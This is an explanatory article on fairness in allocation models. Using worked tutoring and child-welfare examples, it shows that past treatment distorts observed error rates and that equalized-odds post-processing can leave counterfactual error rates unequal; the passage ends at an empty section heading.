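# Why equalizing observed error rates between groups can make counterfactual error rates unequal

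## Observed and counterfactual error rates

Schools, hospitals and public agencies often can't help everyone who could benefit, and many of them use a statistical model to rank people before deciding who gets help. An allocation model is a model whose score helps decide who receives a scarce or intrusive intervention, such as a tutor or a visit from an investigator. Auditors often check such a model for fairness by comparing its error rates across groups. They use recorded outcomes to count the errors, but some of the people in those records were already getting help, and help changes outcomes. A pupil who passed an exam because she had a tutor looks the same in the records as one who would have passed anyway.

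### Tutors and hotlines

Tutoring is the simpler of the two settings that researchers use to study this problem. A school predicts which pupils are likely to fail an exam and offers tutors to those at highest risk. Schools and universities already run similar "early-warning" systems, with mixed results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies. An observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System suggested weak or no effects on students' success. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

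The other setting is child-welfare hotline screening. When someone calls to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation into the family ("screen in" the call). US hotlines receive more than 4.1 million such calls a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020). Los Angeles County received about 50,000 in 2025, concerning 93,000 children, and screened in about 30,000 referrals, according to the *LA County Risk Stratification Model* (2026), a report by the county's Department of Children and Family Services (LA DCFS).

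Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, has scored calls with a model since 2016. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Few places seem to have followed. In December 2025, 21 state and local agencies attended a meeting that federal officials held to promote such models. StateScoop reported that, among them, only California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties that used one. Coston and colleagues had named the same four states in 2020.

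In Allegheny County a person makes the decision, with the score as one input. Using verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers ignored mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. So equal error rates in a score do not guarantee equal treatment by the people who read it. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) acknowledge this limit in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*.

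### Flags, thresholds and errors

An allocation model takes data X about a pupil, such as past marks and attendance, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The school picks a threshold and flags every pupil who scores above it. Ŷ is 1 if the pupil is flagged and 0 otherwise. The school may base the threshold on its budget, since 50 tutors can't serve 500 pupils, or on a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse.

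Write Y for the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 for the bad one: the pupil fails. A "positive" is therefore bad news, as it is with a medical test. (Some papers reverse this. In Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Y = 1 is often the good outcome, such as repaying a loan.)

Now imagine a school district with two groups of 1,000 pupils each. The district has tutored group M more often in the past and group L less often. Set the tutoring aside for a moment and suppose that nobody has a tutor, that 400 pupils in each group go on to fail, and that the model performs identically in both groups. These are the counts for either one:

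| | Fails (Y = 1) | Passes (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (Ŷ = 1)** | 320 true positives | 60 false positives |
| **Not flagged (Ŷ = 0)** | 80 false negatives | 540 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of passing pupils the model flagged (60 out of 600, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of failing pupils it did not flag (80 out of 400, or 20%). The true positive rate is the share of failing pupils it flagged (320 out of 400, or 80%), and it always equals one minus the false negative rate.

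The denominator of each rate is the number of pupils who had a given outcome, which is the total of one column of the table. Anything that moves pupils from one column to the other will therefore change the rates, even if the model flags the same pupils. Effective tutoring does this by moving pupils from the left column to the right.

### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Let T = 1 if a pupil gets a tutor and T = 0 if not. Every pupil then has two potential outcomes: Y1, the result with a tutor, and Y0, the result without one. The file contains only one of them:

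Y = T·Y1 + (1 − T)·Y0

If the pupil had a tutor, the second term vanishes and Y is Y1. If not, the first term vanishes and Y is Y0.

Suppose Ruth, a pupil in group M, would fail without a tutor (Y0 = 1) and pass with one (Y1 = 0). The model correctly flags her, the school gives her a tutor, and she passes, so Y = 1·0 + 0·1 = 0. An auditor would later count her as a false positive under the definitions above, even though the flag was correct and she passed because the school acted on it.

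Three of Ruth's classmates show what else can happen:

| Pupil | Y0 | Y1 | Tutor? | Y | Flagged? | Judged against Y | Judged against Y0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes | false positive | true positive |
| Omar | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | no | true negative | false negative |
| Lena | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes | true positive | true positive |
| Piotr | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes | false positive | false positive |

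Ruth and Omar are averted cases because each would have failed without a tutor. The auditor counts an error for Ruth that the model did not make. The model missed Omar, but a teacher presumably noticed that he was struggling, and the miss is now recorded as a correct call because he passed with a tutor's help. Lena's observed and counterfactual outcomes are the same because she had no tutor, and Piotr's are the same because he did not need the tutor he had.

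A single averted case like Ruth's barely changes group M's observed false positive rate, which goes from 60 in 600 to 61 in 601. The problem arises when many cases are averted and most of them are in one group. Coston and colleagues give an extreme example in which tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will then have a higher observed false positive rate for boys than for girls, and an auditor who calls the model unfair for that reason is wrong.

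Y0 depends on the choice of baseline, the decision under which someone wants to know the risk. For tutoring the natural baseline is no tutor, and for the hotline it is no investigation. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates cases where an organization gives help from cases where it gives an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail. A lender wants to know what happens if it grants the loan, so the baseline is to grant it rather than do nothing.

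The equation for Y also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Coston and colleagues find this reasonable for the hotline, because opening one investigation is unlikely to affect another family's case. The assumption is a little less safe in a classroom, where a tutored pupil may help a friend or free up the teacher's time. A larger problem is that Y0 cannot be observed for anyone who had a tutor, even with better record-keeping, so error rates against Y0 have to be estimated.

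Treated outcomes differ from selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes selective labels as a kind of blindness, in which past decisions hide the outcomes of some cases altogether. A second call to the hotline can come in whether or not anyone investigated the first, so every case has an outcome, and treatment has altered some of them. Placement in foster care, by contrast, occurs only after an investigation, so a screened-out call has no such outcome to alter.

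### Equalized odds, twice

Observed error rates compare the flags with Y. Counterfactual error rates compare the same flags with Y0. With A standing for the group a person belongs to, the definitions line up as follows:

| | Observed | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y0 = 0) |
| False negative rate | P(Ŷ = 0 given Y = 1) | P(Ŷ = 0 given Y0 = 1) |
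| True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y0 = 1) |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ independent of A, given Y | Ŷ independent of A, given Y0 |

The last row is the fairness condition. Hardt and colleagues introduced the observed version, along with a way of adjusting a finished model until it holds. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups it amounts to

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = M, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = L, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1,

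which makes both the false positive rates and the true positive rates equal across groups (and hence the false negative rates too). The counterfactual version, from Coston and colleagues, puts Y0 where Y stood. In the tutoring case it means that a pupil who would fail without a tutor has the same chance of a flag in group M as in group L, and so does a pupil who would pass without one.

Hardt and colleagues called their condition "oblivious" because checking it requires only the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction. This helps an auditor who can't see inside a proprietary model, but it also means that the calculation doesn't include T.

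Equalizing observed error rates has been credited with another advantage, that a perfect predictor always satisfies the condition, but this is guaranteed only for a predictor of the observed outcome, Y. In the classroom where only boys had tutors, a model that perfectly predicts Y0, the outcome without a tutor, satisfies the counterfactual condition and fails the observed one. A model that perfectly predicted Y would satisfy the observed condition, but it would not flag any boy whom a tutor had kept from failing. If the school then gave tutors only to flagged pupils, those boys would lose theirs.

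### A different use of the word "counterfactual"

Fairness researchers also use "counterfactual" for something else. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine a different person rather than a different decision. In their sense a prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed to match. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive as a member of group a. For someone with features x who is in fact in group a, the condition is

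P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. One of their examples is an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Suppose people of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer overcharges them, and the condition catches it, because the same driver born into another race might well have bought a car of another colour.

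Counterfactual error rates change only the treatment, T, and leave race and sex as they are. Coston and colleagues discuss them under the heading "Counterfactual Fairness", a term Kusner and colleagues use for a different notion, which changes race or sex itself. Coston and colleagues reject that notion for allocation, mainly because it can deny help to people who are owed it. In their example, a girl is likely to fail because her parents and teachers never gave her the support they would have given a boy. Had she been male all along, she would be doing fine, so the notion implies that she needs no tutor, when in fact she needs one because of the discrimination. Their technical objection is that estimating this kind of counterfactual requires either discarding important predictors, such as a person's prior history, or specifying a complete causal model, and they doubt that anyone knows enough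 about child welfare to do that.

The example of the girl is persuasive partly because she would want a tutor. A county investigation is less clearly a benefit, so the argument for the hotline has to rest on duty to the child. Mishler and colleagues argue that screeners must act when a child is in danger, so it would be inappropriate for them to base their decisions on what the danger would be if the child had been of a different race since birth.

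### When to predict risk without treatment

The discussion so far assumes that Y0 is the outcome worth predicting, which is true if the help is meant for those who would be worst off without it. Child-welfare screening follows this principle, since screeners must screen in any child who appears to be in danger, even if intervention is unlikely to succeed. Others apply the principle to help in general. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) defends giving weight to need because people often consider it worthwhile in itself to help those in high need, even if they benefit less than others would.

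Risk is also a good guide when pupils at higher risk benefit more. Suppose a tutor prevents the same fraction s of pupils who would otherwise fail from failing, at every level of risk, and never causes anyone to fail. A pupil's expected benefit is then s × P(Y0 = 1 | X), so ranking pupils by benefit gives the same order as ranking them by risk.

An intervention may help people at lower risk more than people at higher risk. For example, a tutor might cut one pupil's risk of failing from 90% to 85% and another's from 50% to 20%. A district that wants as few failures as possible should give its last tutor to the second pupil. To make that choice, it needs to predict the reduction in risk, E[Y0 − Y1 | X], which depends on Y1 as well as Y0. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that assigned job services to unemployed people according to how long they were predicted to stay on benefits.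 The predictions were decent but generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

Sharma and Wilder's *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares choosing people by risk with choosing them by expected benefit, using data from five randomized trials of treatments ranging from job training to smaller school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. Choosing people by expected benefit beat choosing them by risk, often even for a policymaker who cared more about the worst off. This result required accurate estimates of benefit, which Sharma and Wilder simulated by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. Most of the trials had collected too little data to produce such estimates. An agency with ordinary records may be able to predict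 only risk with any confidence, even if it would prefer to choose people by benefit. Coston and colleagues offer their error rates mainly for decision-makers who want to intervene in the riskiest cases.

A model trained on Y without regard to T predicts a third quantity, the risk of a bad outcome under the past mix of treatment and non-treatment. Hardly anyone would choose to predict this, but Liu and colleagues find that such models are more common in practice than the alternatives. Audits that judge a model against Y depend on the same mix. When past treatment has averted more bad outcomes in one group than in another, adjusting a model to equalize its observed error rates can make its counterfactual error rates unequal, even if they were equal to begin with.

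## How equalized-odds post-processing works

When a model's error rates differ between groups, its owner can gather better data and retrain it. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed a less expensive method that leaves the model unchanged and randomly changes some of its flags afterwards, with probabilities that depend on each person's group. It needs nothing from the model except its outputs, so it works even on a proprietary model. The method is still in regular use. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomized post-processing as its benchmark for equalizing error rates, and two widely used open-source fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, include a version of it.

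### Eight counts

The method's only input is the joint distribution of three things: the flag, the group and the recorded outcome. With two groups, that comes to eight counts. Here they are for the tutoring district, which now uses a cruder model than before (it flags 440 pupils in each group, up from 380) and has records from a year in which tutors were at work, more of them in group M:

| | Failed, flagged | Failed, not flagged | Passed, flagged | Passed, not flagged |
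|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group M** | 104 | 56 | 336 | 504 |
| **Group L** | 248 | 72 | 192 | 488 |

In group M, 160 pupils failed and 840 passed. The model had flagged 65% of those who failed and 40% of those who passed. In group L, 320 failed and 680 passed, and the model had flagged 77.5% of those who failed and 28.2% of those who passed. On these figures the model performs worse for group M, where it misses a larger share of the pupils who fail and wrongly flags a larger share of those who pass.

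Hardt and colleagues point out that aggregate data are enough to work out the probabilities, so an agency could do this in a way that protects individuals' privacy. To apply the probabilities to a new pupil, the district needs to know whether the model flagged the pupil and which group the pupil belongs to.

### Where random flips can take a group

Each group can be plotted as a point, with its false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis. Group M is at (0.40, 0.65) and group L is at (0.282, 0.775). Equalized odds holds when the two points coincide.

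Random flips move a point. Let k be the probability that a flagged pupil keeps the flag, and g the probability that an unflagged pupil gains one. Then

new FPR = k × FPR + g × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = k × TPR + g × (1 − TPR)

Setting k and g to their extreme values gives four corners. For group M they are:

| k | g | Effect | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Flag nobody | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | Leave the flags alone | (0.40, 0.65) |
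| 0 | 1 | Reverse every flag | (0.60, 0.35) |
| 1 | 1 | Flag everybody | (1, 1) |

Values of k and g between 0 and 1 give weighted averages of these corners, so group M's reachable points fill the four-sided region that the corners enclose (their convex hull). No point outside it is reachable, because someone who knows only the flag and the group can adjust only k and g. Group L's region has corners at (0, 0), (0.282, 0.775), (0.718, 0.225) and (1, 1). The model separates failing pupils from passing pupils more sharply in L than in M, so L's region is larger, and it contains all of M's.

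### Choosing the cheapest shared point

Any point in both regions satisfies equalized odds, including the useless ones. A district that flags nobody treats both groups alike. To choose among the shared points, someone has to put a price on mistakes. Suppose that missing a pupil who fails costs three times as much as a false alarm. Across both groups 480 pupils failed and 1,520 passed, so at a shared point the total cost is

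1,520 × FPR + 3 × 480 × (1 − TPR)

The unknowns are the four probabilities, k and g for each group. The cost is linear in them, and so are the two constraints (equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates), which makes this a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves at once. A linear cost always has a minimum at a corner of the region it ranges over. Since the shared region is group M's region, only four corners need checking:

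| Shared point | False alarms | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 480 | 1,440 |
| Group M's own point | 608 | 168 | 1,112 |
| Group M's flags reversed | 912 | 312 | 1,848 |
| Flag everybody | 1,520 | 0 | 1,520 |

Group M's own point is the cheapest, so M's flags stay exactly as they were (k = 1, g = 0). Group L has to move from (0.282, 0.775) to (0.40, 0.65), which means solving

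0.282k + 0.718g = 0.40

0.775k + 0.225g = 0.65

In the solution, each flagged pupil in group L keeps the flag with probability k = 0.764, and each unflagged pupil in that group gains one with probability g = 0.257.

On average, about 104 pupils in group L lose their flags and about 144 others gain one. The model now catches 208 of L's failing pupils, down from 248, and raises 272 false alarms, up from 192. The two groups' error rates match because L's got worse, while nothing changed for group M. Under the district's weights, the total loss rose from 912 to 1,112. The number of flags in L also rose from 440 to 480, since the program doesn't limit the number of tutors. These error rates are measured against recorded outcomes. Changing the flags also shifts the counterfactual error rates, which the program never computes.

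The best fair policy depends on how heavily a miss is weighted relative to a false alarm. Group M's point stays optimal as long as a miss is weighted between about 1.9 and 5.4 times as heavily as a false alarm. Below that range the best fair policy is to flag nobody, and above it the best is to flag everybody. An early version of AIF360 doesn't let the user set this ratio. It minimizes the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which would also pick M's point here. The best solution may also not be unique. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) gives the case in which exactly half of all outcomes are positive, where raising all four probabilities by the same amount can leave the total error unchanged. Two solvers could therefore return different probabilities and flag different numbers of people.

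Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the true positive rates. The district could meet it by keeping each existing flag in group L with probability 0.839 and adding no new ones. The cost would be 1,001, so a little over half of the extra cost of equalized odds comes from the false alarms it adds in group L.

### From flags to scores

A flag contains less information than the score it summarizes. A district that has the scores can move the threshold as well as flip flags, which usually gives it better options.

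Take one group and slide the threshold t from high to low. At first the model flags nobody, then the highest-scoring pupils, and eventually everyone. The path that the group's point follows is its ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name left over from signal processing):

C(t) = ( P(R > t given Y = 0), P(R > t given Y = 1) )

where R is the score. A curve that bows towards the top left corner belongs to a group whose outcomes the score predicts well. A score that is no better than guessing follows the diagonal.

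If the two groups' curves cross, the district can put both groups at the crossing by using a different threshold for each, with no randomness. But the curves may meet only at the ends, where everyone or no one is flagged, or cross at a point the district would not want. In that case, it can use a mixed threshold. For example, it might flag every pupil in L who scores above 0.7, none who scores below 0.4, and those in between with a fixed probability. Changing that probability moves the group's point along the straight line between two points on its curve, and such lines cover the whole area between the curve and the diagonal.

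The combinations of true and false positive rates that every group can reach are therefore those under all of the groups' ROC curves, and the best of these lie on the lowest curve at each false positive rate. However the two kinds of error are weighted, the corrected model performs only as well as the score does for the group it predicts worst. If one group's curve is above the others at every false positive rate, the corrected model is less accurate for that group than the score would allow.

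An example in the Fairlearn documentation shows how much accuracy a group can lose. Fairlearn's *Threshold optimizer* applies equalized odds by race to a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. It chooses randomly between two thresholds for each group and can also ignore a patient's score at random. Asian patients have the highest ROC curve, so the software ignores their scores 44.5% of the time and instead predicts readmission with probability 0.511. As a result, an Asian patient with the highest possible score has about a 78% chance of being predicted to return, and one with the lowest possible score has a 23% chance. For white patients, the chances are about 96% and 4%. The documentation warns that philosophers call this "leveling down", that predictions made regardless of a person's features are unacceptable in some applications, and that separate rules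 for each group may count as disparate treatment under US law.

Hardt and colleagues see the dependence on the worst-predicted group as an advantage. A lender that can do no better than its worst curve has a reason to improve that curve, such as by collecting data that predict well for a minority it had neglected. They say the method moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker. This is a reasonable account of lending, where the decision-maker loses profit, but it fits tutoring less well. The district loses nothing comparable, and the burden falls on the 40 failing pupils in group L whom the corrected model no longer flags.

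### Credit scores

To see what the conditions cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues applied them to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with borrowers divided into four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). Here Y = 1 means the borrower doesn't default, so a false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults. They assumed that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default, which makes a false positive 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as turning away somebody who wouldn't default.

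The benchmark was a lender free to set whichever threshold made the most money in each group. The other policies earned these shares of its profit:

| Policy | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify in each group | 80.2% |
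| Demographic parity | The same share of each whole group qualifies | 69.8% |

The race-blind lender gave up almost no profit, but among borrowers who would have repaid, Black borrowers were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers. Equalized odds reduced profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity did. The score predicted default best for white borrowers, and equalized odds prevents the lender from using that extra accuracy to screen out white defaulters.

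The order of the policies is more believable than the percentages. Hardt and colleagues counted someone as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account, partly because this measure showed the differences between the policies more clearly. By this measure, the default rate at the usual cutoff for prime loans is 18%, compared with about 2% for an individual new loan. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses the same data but gives no profit figures, because the costs are rather arbitrary and because nobody can retrain a proprietary score from aggregate statistics, so the estimates may overstate how much profit each condition loses. It also reports that 174,047 people had both a score and an outcome, well short of the full sample.

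### When post-processing is the best available correction

Hardt and colleagues proved that building fairness into training has no advantage over correcting the model afterward if the score is Bayes optimal. A Bayes optimal score equals the true probability of the outcome given everything known about the person, E[Y | X, A]. The best equalized-odds predictor of any kind can then be derived from the score and the group alone.

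The proof shows that for any predictor that satisfies equalized odds and uses all of a pupil's data, a second predictor can achieve the same error rates using only the pupil's score and group. The second predictor draws the data of a random pupil with the same score and group, and applies the first predictor's rule to that data. Among pupils with the same score, the rest of the data carries no further information about who will fail, so the two predictors have exactly the same error rates.

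Real scores are never quite optimal, and the guarantee weakens gradually as they depart from the optimal score. Within each group and outcome, the share of people above a given threshold can differ between the real score and the optimal one. If d is the largest such difference over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, and losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the corrected predictor's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most 2√2 × d. For example, if d is one percentage point, the excess is at most 0.028.

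*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which post-processing performs badly because the condition fails. In the example, half of all people have Y = 1. Group membership A matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a single feature X matches it 90% of the time, independently of the group once the outcome is known. A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will use A and ignore X. It is wrong 5% of the time, and it flags everybody in one group and nobody in the other. The flag therefore adds no information beyond group membership, so the best equalized-odds predictor that post-processing can produce is wrong half the time. Predicting X instead would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10% of the time.

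This is consistent with the optimality result, because the model lost the information in X when it reduced everything to a yes or a no. A full probability would have preserved it. Woodworth and colleagues found that the same failure can occur even with a model that outputs a number, if the model has to be simple. For example, a linear model limited to one input would choose A and discard X. They concluded that training itself has to take account of fairness, followed by post-processing on fresh data to remove any remaining discrimination.

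To see how often this happens with real data, Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models on US census data and a survey of medical spending. Some were trained with methods that build fairness into the training or into the data beforehand. They then took the most accurate model for each task and post-processed it to various levels of equality. The result matched or beat every other model at every level. They saw no sign of the counterexamples, probably because modern methods such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) get close to the true probabilities on data of this kind. Hardt has an obvious interest in the answer, but the experiment was large and its code is public. It covers only data in tables, which is also what schools and child-welfare agencies mostly have. The comparison is slightly complicated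 because, for three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had itself come from a fairness method, so post-processing was building on one of the methods it was being compared with.

Cruz and Hardt also suggest reducing the leveling down by tolerating some gap between groups' error rates. Exact equality usually requires randomizing some predictions for every group but one. In one of their examples, tolerating a gap of five percentage points removed the need for randomness. They published software that supports this. Fairlearn added a tolerance setting in version 0.13.0, but doesn't support it for equalized odds.

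### Small samples and random flags

Everything above assumes that the joint distribution is known. A district has only a sample, and group M's true positive rate of 65% is based on 160 pupils, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Equal rates in last year's records therefore don't guarantee equal rates next year. Exact equality may be impossible even within the sample. As Woodworth and colleagues observe, if one group has two failing pupils and the other has three, a model can flag none, half or all of the two, and none, a third, two thirds or all of the three, so the rates match only when it flags none or all of the failing pupils in both groups.

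Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's version of equalized-odds post-processing in eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and school performance, with two or three models for each. On fresh test records, the gap in error rates shrank in 15 of 21 cases and grew in six. The gap fell from 0.528 to 0.007 for gradient boosting on data about law students, and rose from 0.073 to 0.177 for one model on a set of agricultural loans.

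Some of these failures reflect how people apply and measure the method more than the method itself. Three of the six involved random forests, a type of model that can fit its training records almost perfectly. Thresholds chosen on those same records then work poorly for new people, which Narla confirmed for a related constraint by choosing the thresholds on records held back from training. Tiny groups also distort the measurements. The criminal justice test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and without them one model's initial gap of 1.000 would have been 0.296. The other three failures started from gaps below 0.08, where there was little to correct and noise could easily affect the result.

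Because the post-processing uses randomness, two pupils in group L with identical records can receive different flags, and the same pupil can receive different flags on different days. If a parent asks why her son lost his flag, the explanation may be chance. Narla's results changed from run to run until he fixed the seed of the random number generator in Fairlearn's prediction step.

### Reliable targets and causal stories

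Hardt and colleagues recommend their method only when better features and more data are no longer an option, and they regard unequal error rates as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness. Their first piece of advice to users is to choose a reliable target variable, Y, because the method treats Y as the truth. They warn that the measurement of Y may be unreliable or biased, which only someone who knows the field can judge.

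*Classification* points out that the usual mathematics of prediction assumes that acting on a prediction can't change the outcome. Tutoring can change it, so the optimality result applies to predictors of the recorded outcome, not to predictors of who would fail without a tutor.

Hardt and colleagues prove that no test based only on the outcome, the group and the score can distinguish certain causal scenarios, so more data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. They construct two such scenarios. In the first, group membership affects the outcome directly, and the most accurate score adds a bonus or penalty for a person's group to an otherwise fair measure, such as a driving record, which looks like profiling. In the second, group membership affects wealth, and wealth alone determines whether someone repays a loan, so the most accurate score is wealth and doesn't use the group. With suitably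 chosen numbers, both scenarios produce the same joint distribution of outcome, group, best score and corrected score, so any such test must pass both scores or fail both. Equalized odds fails both, and its correction removes a group penalty in the first scenario but introduces a group adjustment in the second.

Recording more features doesn't help unless someone knows what they mean, because the same dataset, with all of them included, fits either explanation. The tutoring district has the same difficulty. Group M's point at (0.40, 0.65) could come from a model that is bad at recognizing which of M's pupils are struggling. It could also arise if the model recognized them as well as it did L's and tutors then kept many of them from failing. Both cases would produce the same eight counts and the same flips.

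## How past treatment changes observed error rates

In the invented district, the tutors account for the whole difference between the groups. The model identifies struggling pupils equally well in M and L. A real district could not check this, but an invented example can include every pupil's result both with and without a tutor.

### Behind the eight counts

Pupils are "at risk" if they would fail without a tutor (Y0 = 1) and "safe" if they would pass without one (Y0 = 0). Each group has 400 at-risk pupils and 600 safe ones. The model flags 320 at-risk pupils and 120 safe ones in each group. Its counterfactual true positive rate (cTPR) is therefore 80% and its counterfactual false positive rate (cFPR) is 20% in each group, so it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds exactly.

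Suppose also that tutoring always works, so every at-risk pupil with a tutor passes. In group M, tutors reached 216 of the 320 flagged at-risk pupils and 24 of the 80 unflagged ones. In group L they reached 72 and 8. Some safe pupils had tutors too, but they would have passed anyway, so their tutors don't affect any of the counts:

| | Group M | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed, flagged** | 320 − 216 = 104 | 320 − 72 = 248 |
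| **Failed, not flagged** | 80 − 24 = 56 | 80 − 8 = 72 |
| **Passed, flagged** | 120 + 216 = 336 | 120 + 72 = 192 |
| **Passed, not flagged** | 480 + 24 = 504 | 480 + 8 = 488 |

These eight counts produced the flip probabilities for group L, so the observed rates are the same as before. The false positive rate is 40% for M and 28.2% for L, and the true positive rate is 65% for M and 77.5% for L. The model appeared to perform worse for M only because M had three times as many averted cases, 240 against 80.

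### A formula for each rate

The same calculation works for any group. Let n be the share of the group that is at risk, which Mishler and colleagues call the need rate. Let r be the share of at-risk people whose bad outcome was averted by treatment, r1 the same share among at-risk people the model flagged, and r0 the share among those it did not flag. Then r = cTPR × r1 + (1 − cTPR) × r0.

Assume for now that treatment never harms anyone. Then everybody with a good recorded outcome is either a safe person or an averted case. Safe people make up 1 − n of the group, and the model flags a share cFPR of them. Averted cases make up n × r of the group, and the flagged ones make up cTPR × n × r1. Dividing the flagged people by all the people with good outcomes gives

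observed FPR = [cFPR × (1 − n) + cTPR × n × r1] / [(1 − n) + n × r]

The people with bad recorded outcomes are the at-risk people whom treatment did not save, either because they had none or because it failed. Among them, the flagged ones make up cTPR × n × (1 − r1) of the group and the unflagged ones make up (1 − cTPR) × n × (1 − r0). The need rate cancels, leaving

observed TPR = cTPR × (1 − r1) / [cTPR × (1 − r1) + (1 − cTPR) × (1 − r0)]

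For group M, n = 0.4, r1 = 0.675, r0 = 0.3 and r = 0.6, which gives 0.336/0.84 = 40% and 0.26/0.40 = 65%, as before.

The observed false positive rate is a weighted average of the model's flagging rates for safe people and for averted cases. In both M and L, the model flagged 20% of the safe pupils and 90% of the averted cases. But averted cases make up 29% of M's passing pupils and only 12% of L's, so they raise M's observed rate more. The observed rate is higher than the counterfactual rate whenever the model flags averted cases more often than safe people, which a reasonable predictor of Y0 will usually do.

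Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) derive the same rule in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* for a different problem, evaluating scores that courts use to predict reoffending when the records show only arrests. People who reoffend but escape arrest ("hidden recidivists") have a good recorded outcome and a bad true one, so they play the same role in the algebra as averted cases.

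The formula for the true positive rate is simpler in odds, the number of flagged people divided by the number of unflagged people. The observed odds equal the counterfactual odds multiplied by (1 − r1)/(1 − r0). If treatment saves the same share of flagged and unflagged at-risk people, the observed true positive rate is correct, however much treatment there was. If it saves a larger share of the flagged people, the observed rate is too low. Among M's at-risk pupils, the counterfactual odds of a flag are 4 to 1, so the observed odds are 4 × 0.325/0.7, or about 1.86, which gives an observed true positive rate of 65%.

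So the observed true positive rate depends partly on how often past decision-makers helped the same people the model flags. If teachers get tutors for flagged pupils who would otherwise have failed, and those pupils pass, they no longer count as true positives. The same problem arises in medicine. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated tests of a model that predicts risk without treatment on patients, some of whom later received treatment. Ignoring the treatment made the model look worse, both at separating high-risk from low-risk patients and at predicting how many would have the bad outcome. The researchers expect the effect to be greater when doctors selectively treat high-risk patients, because treatment then brings those patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's.

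In the extreme case, the district tutors every flagged pupil and nobody else. In each group, all 320 flagged at-risk pupils pass, and only the 80 at-risk pupils the model missed fail. The model's observed true positive rate is now 0 out of 80, and its observed false positive rate is 440 out of 920, or 48%. By these figures the model is far worse than guessing, although it flags the same pupils as before and every flag on an at-risk pupil led to tutoring that prevented a failure.

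The formulas depend on both how many cases treatment averted and how many of those the model had flagged, so knowing only the first number would not be enough to undo the distortion. Fogliato and colleagues calculate the range of true error rates that a given number of hidden cases allows. For group M, which had 240 averted cases, this range is wide. If the model had flagged none of those pupils, its cTPR would be 104/400, or 26%, and its cFPR 336/600, or 56%. If it had flagged all of them, its cTPR would be 86% and its cFPR 16%. The same eight counts are therefore consistent with a model that is worse than chance for group M and with one that is very good.

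Fogliato and colleagues found similar uncertainty in real data on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. They supposed that white defendants had reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants, which meant that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without it being recorded. The racial gaps in error rates were larger than in the recorded data for most ways of dividing those people between high and low scores.

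### When treatment can do harm

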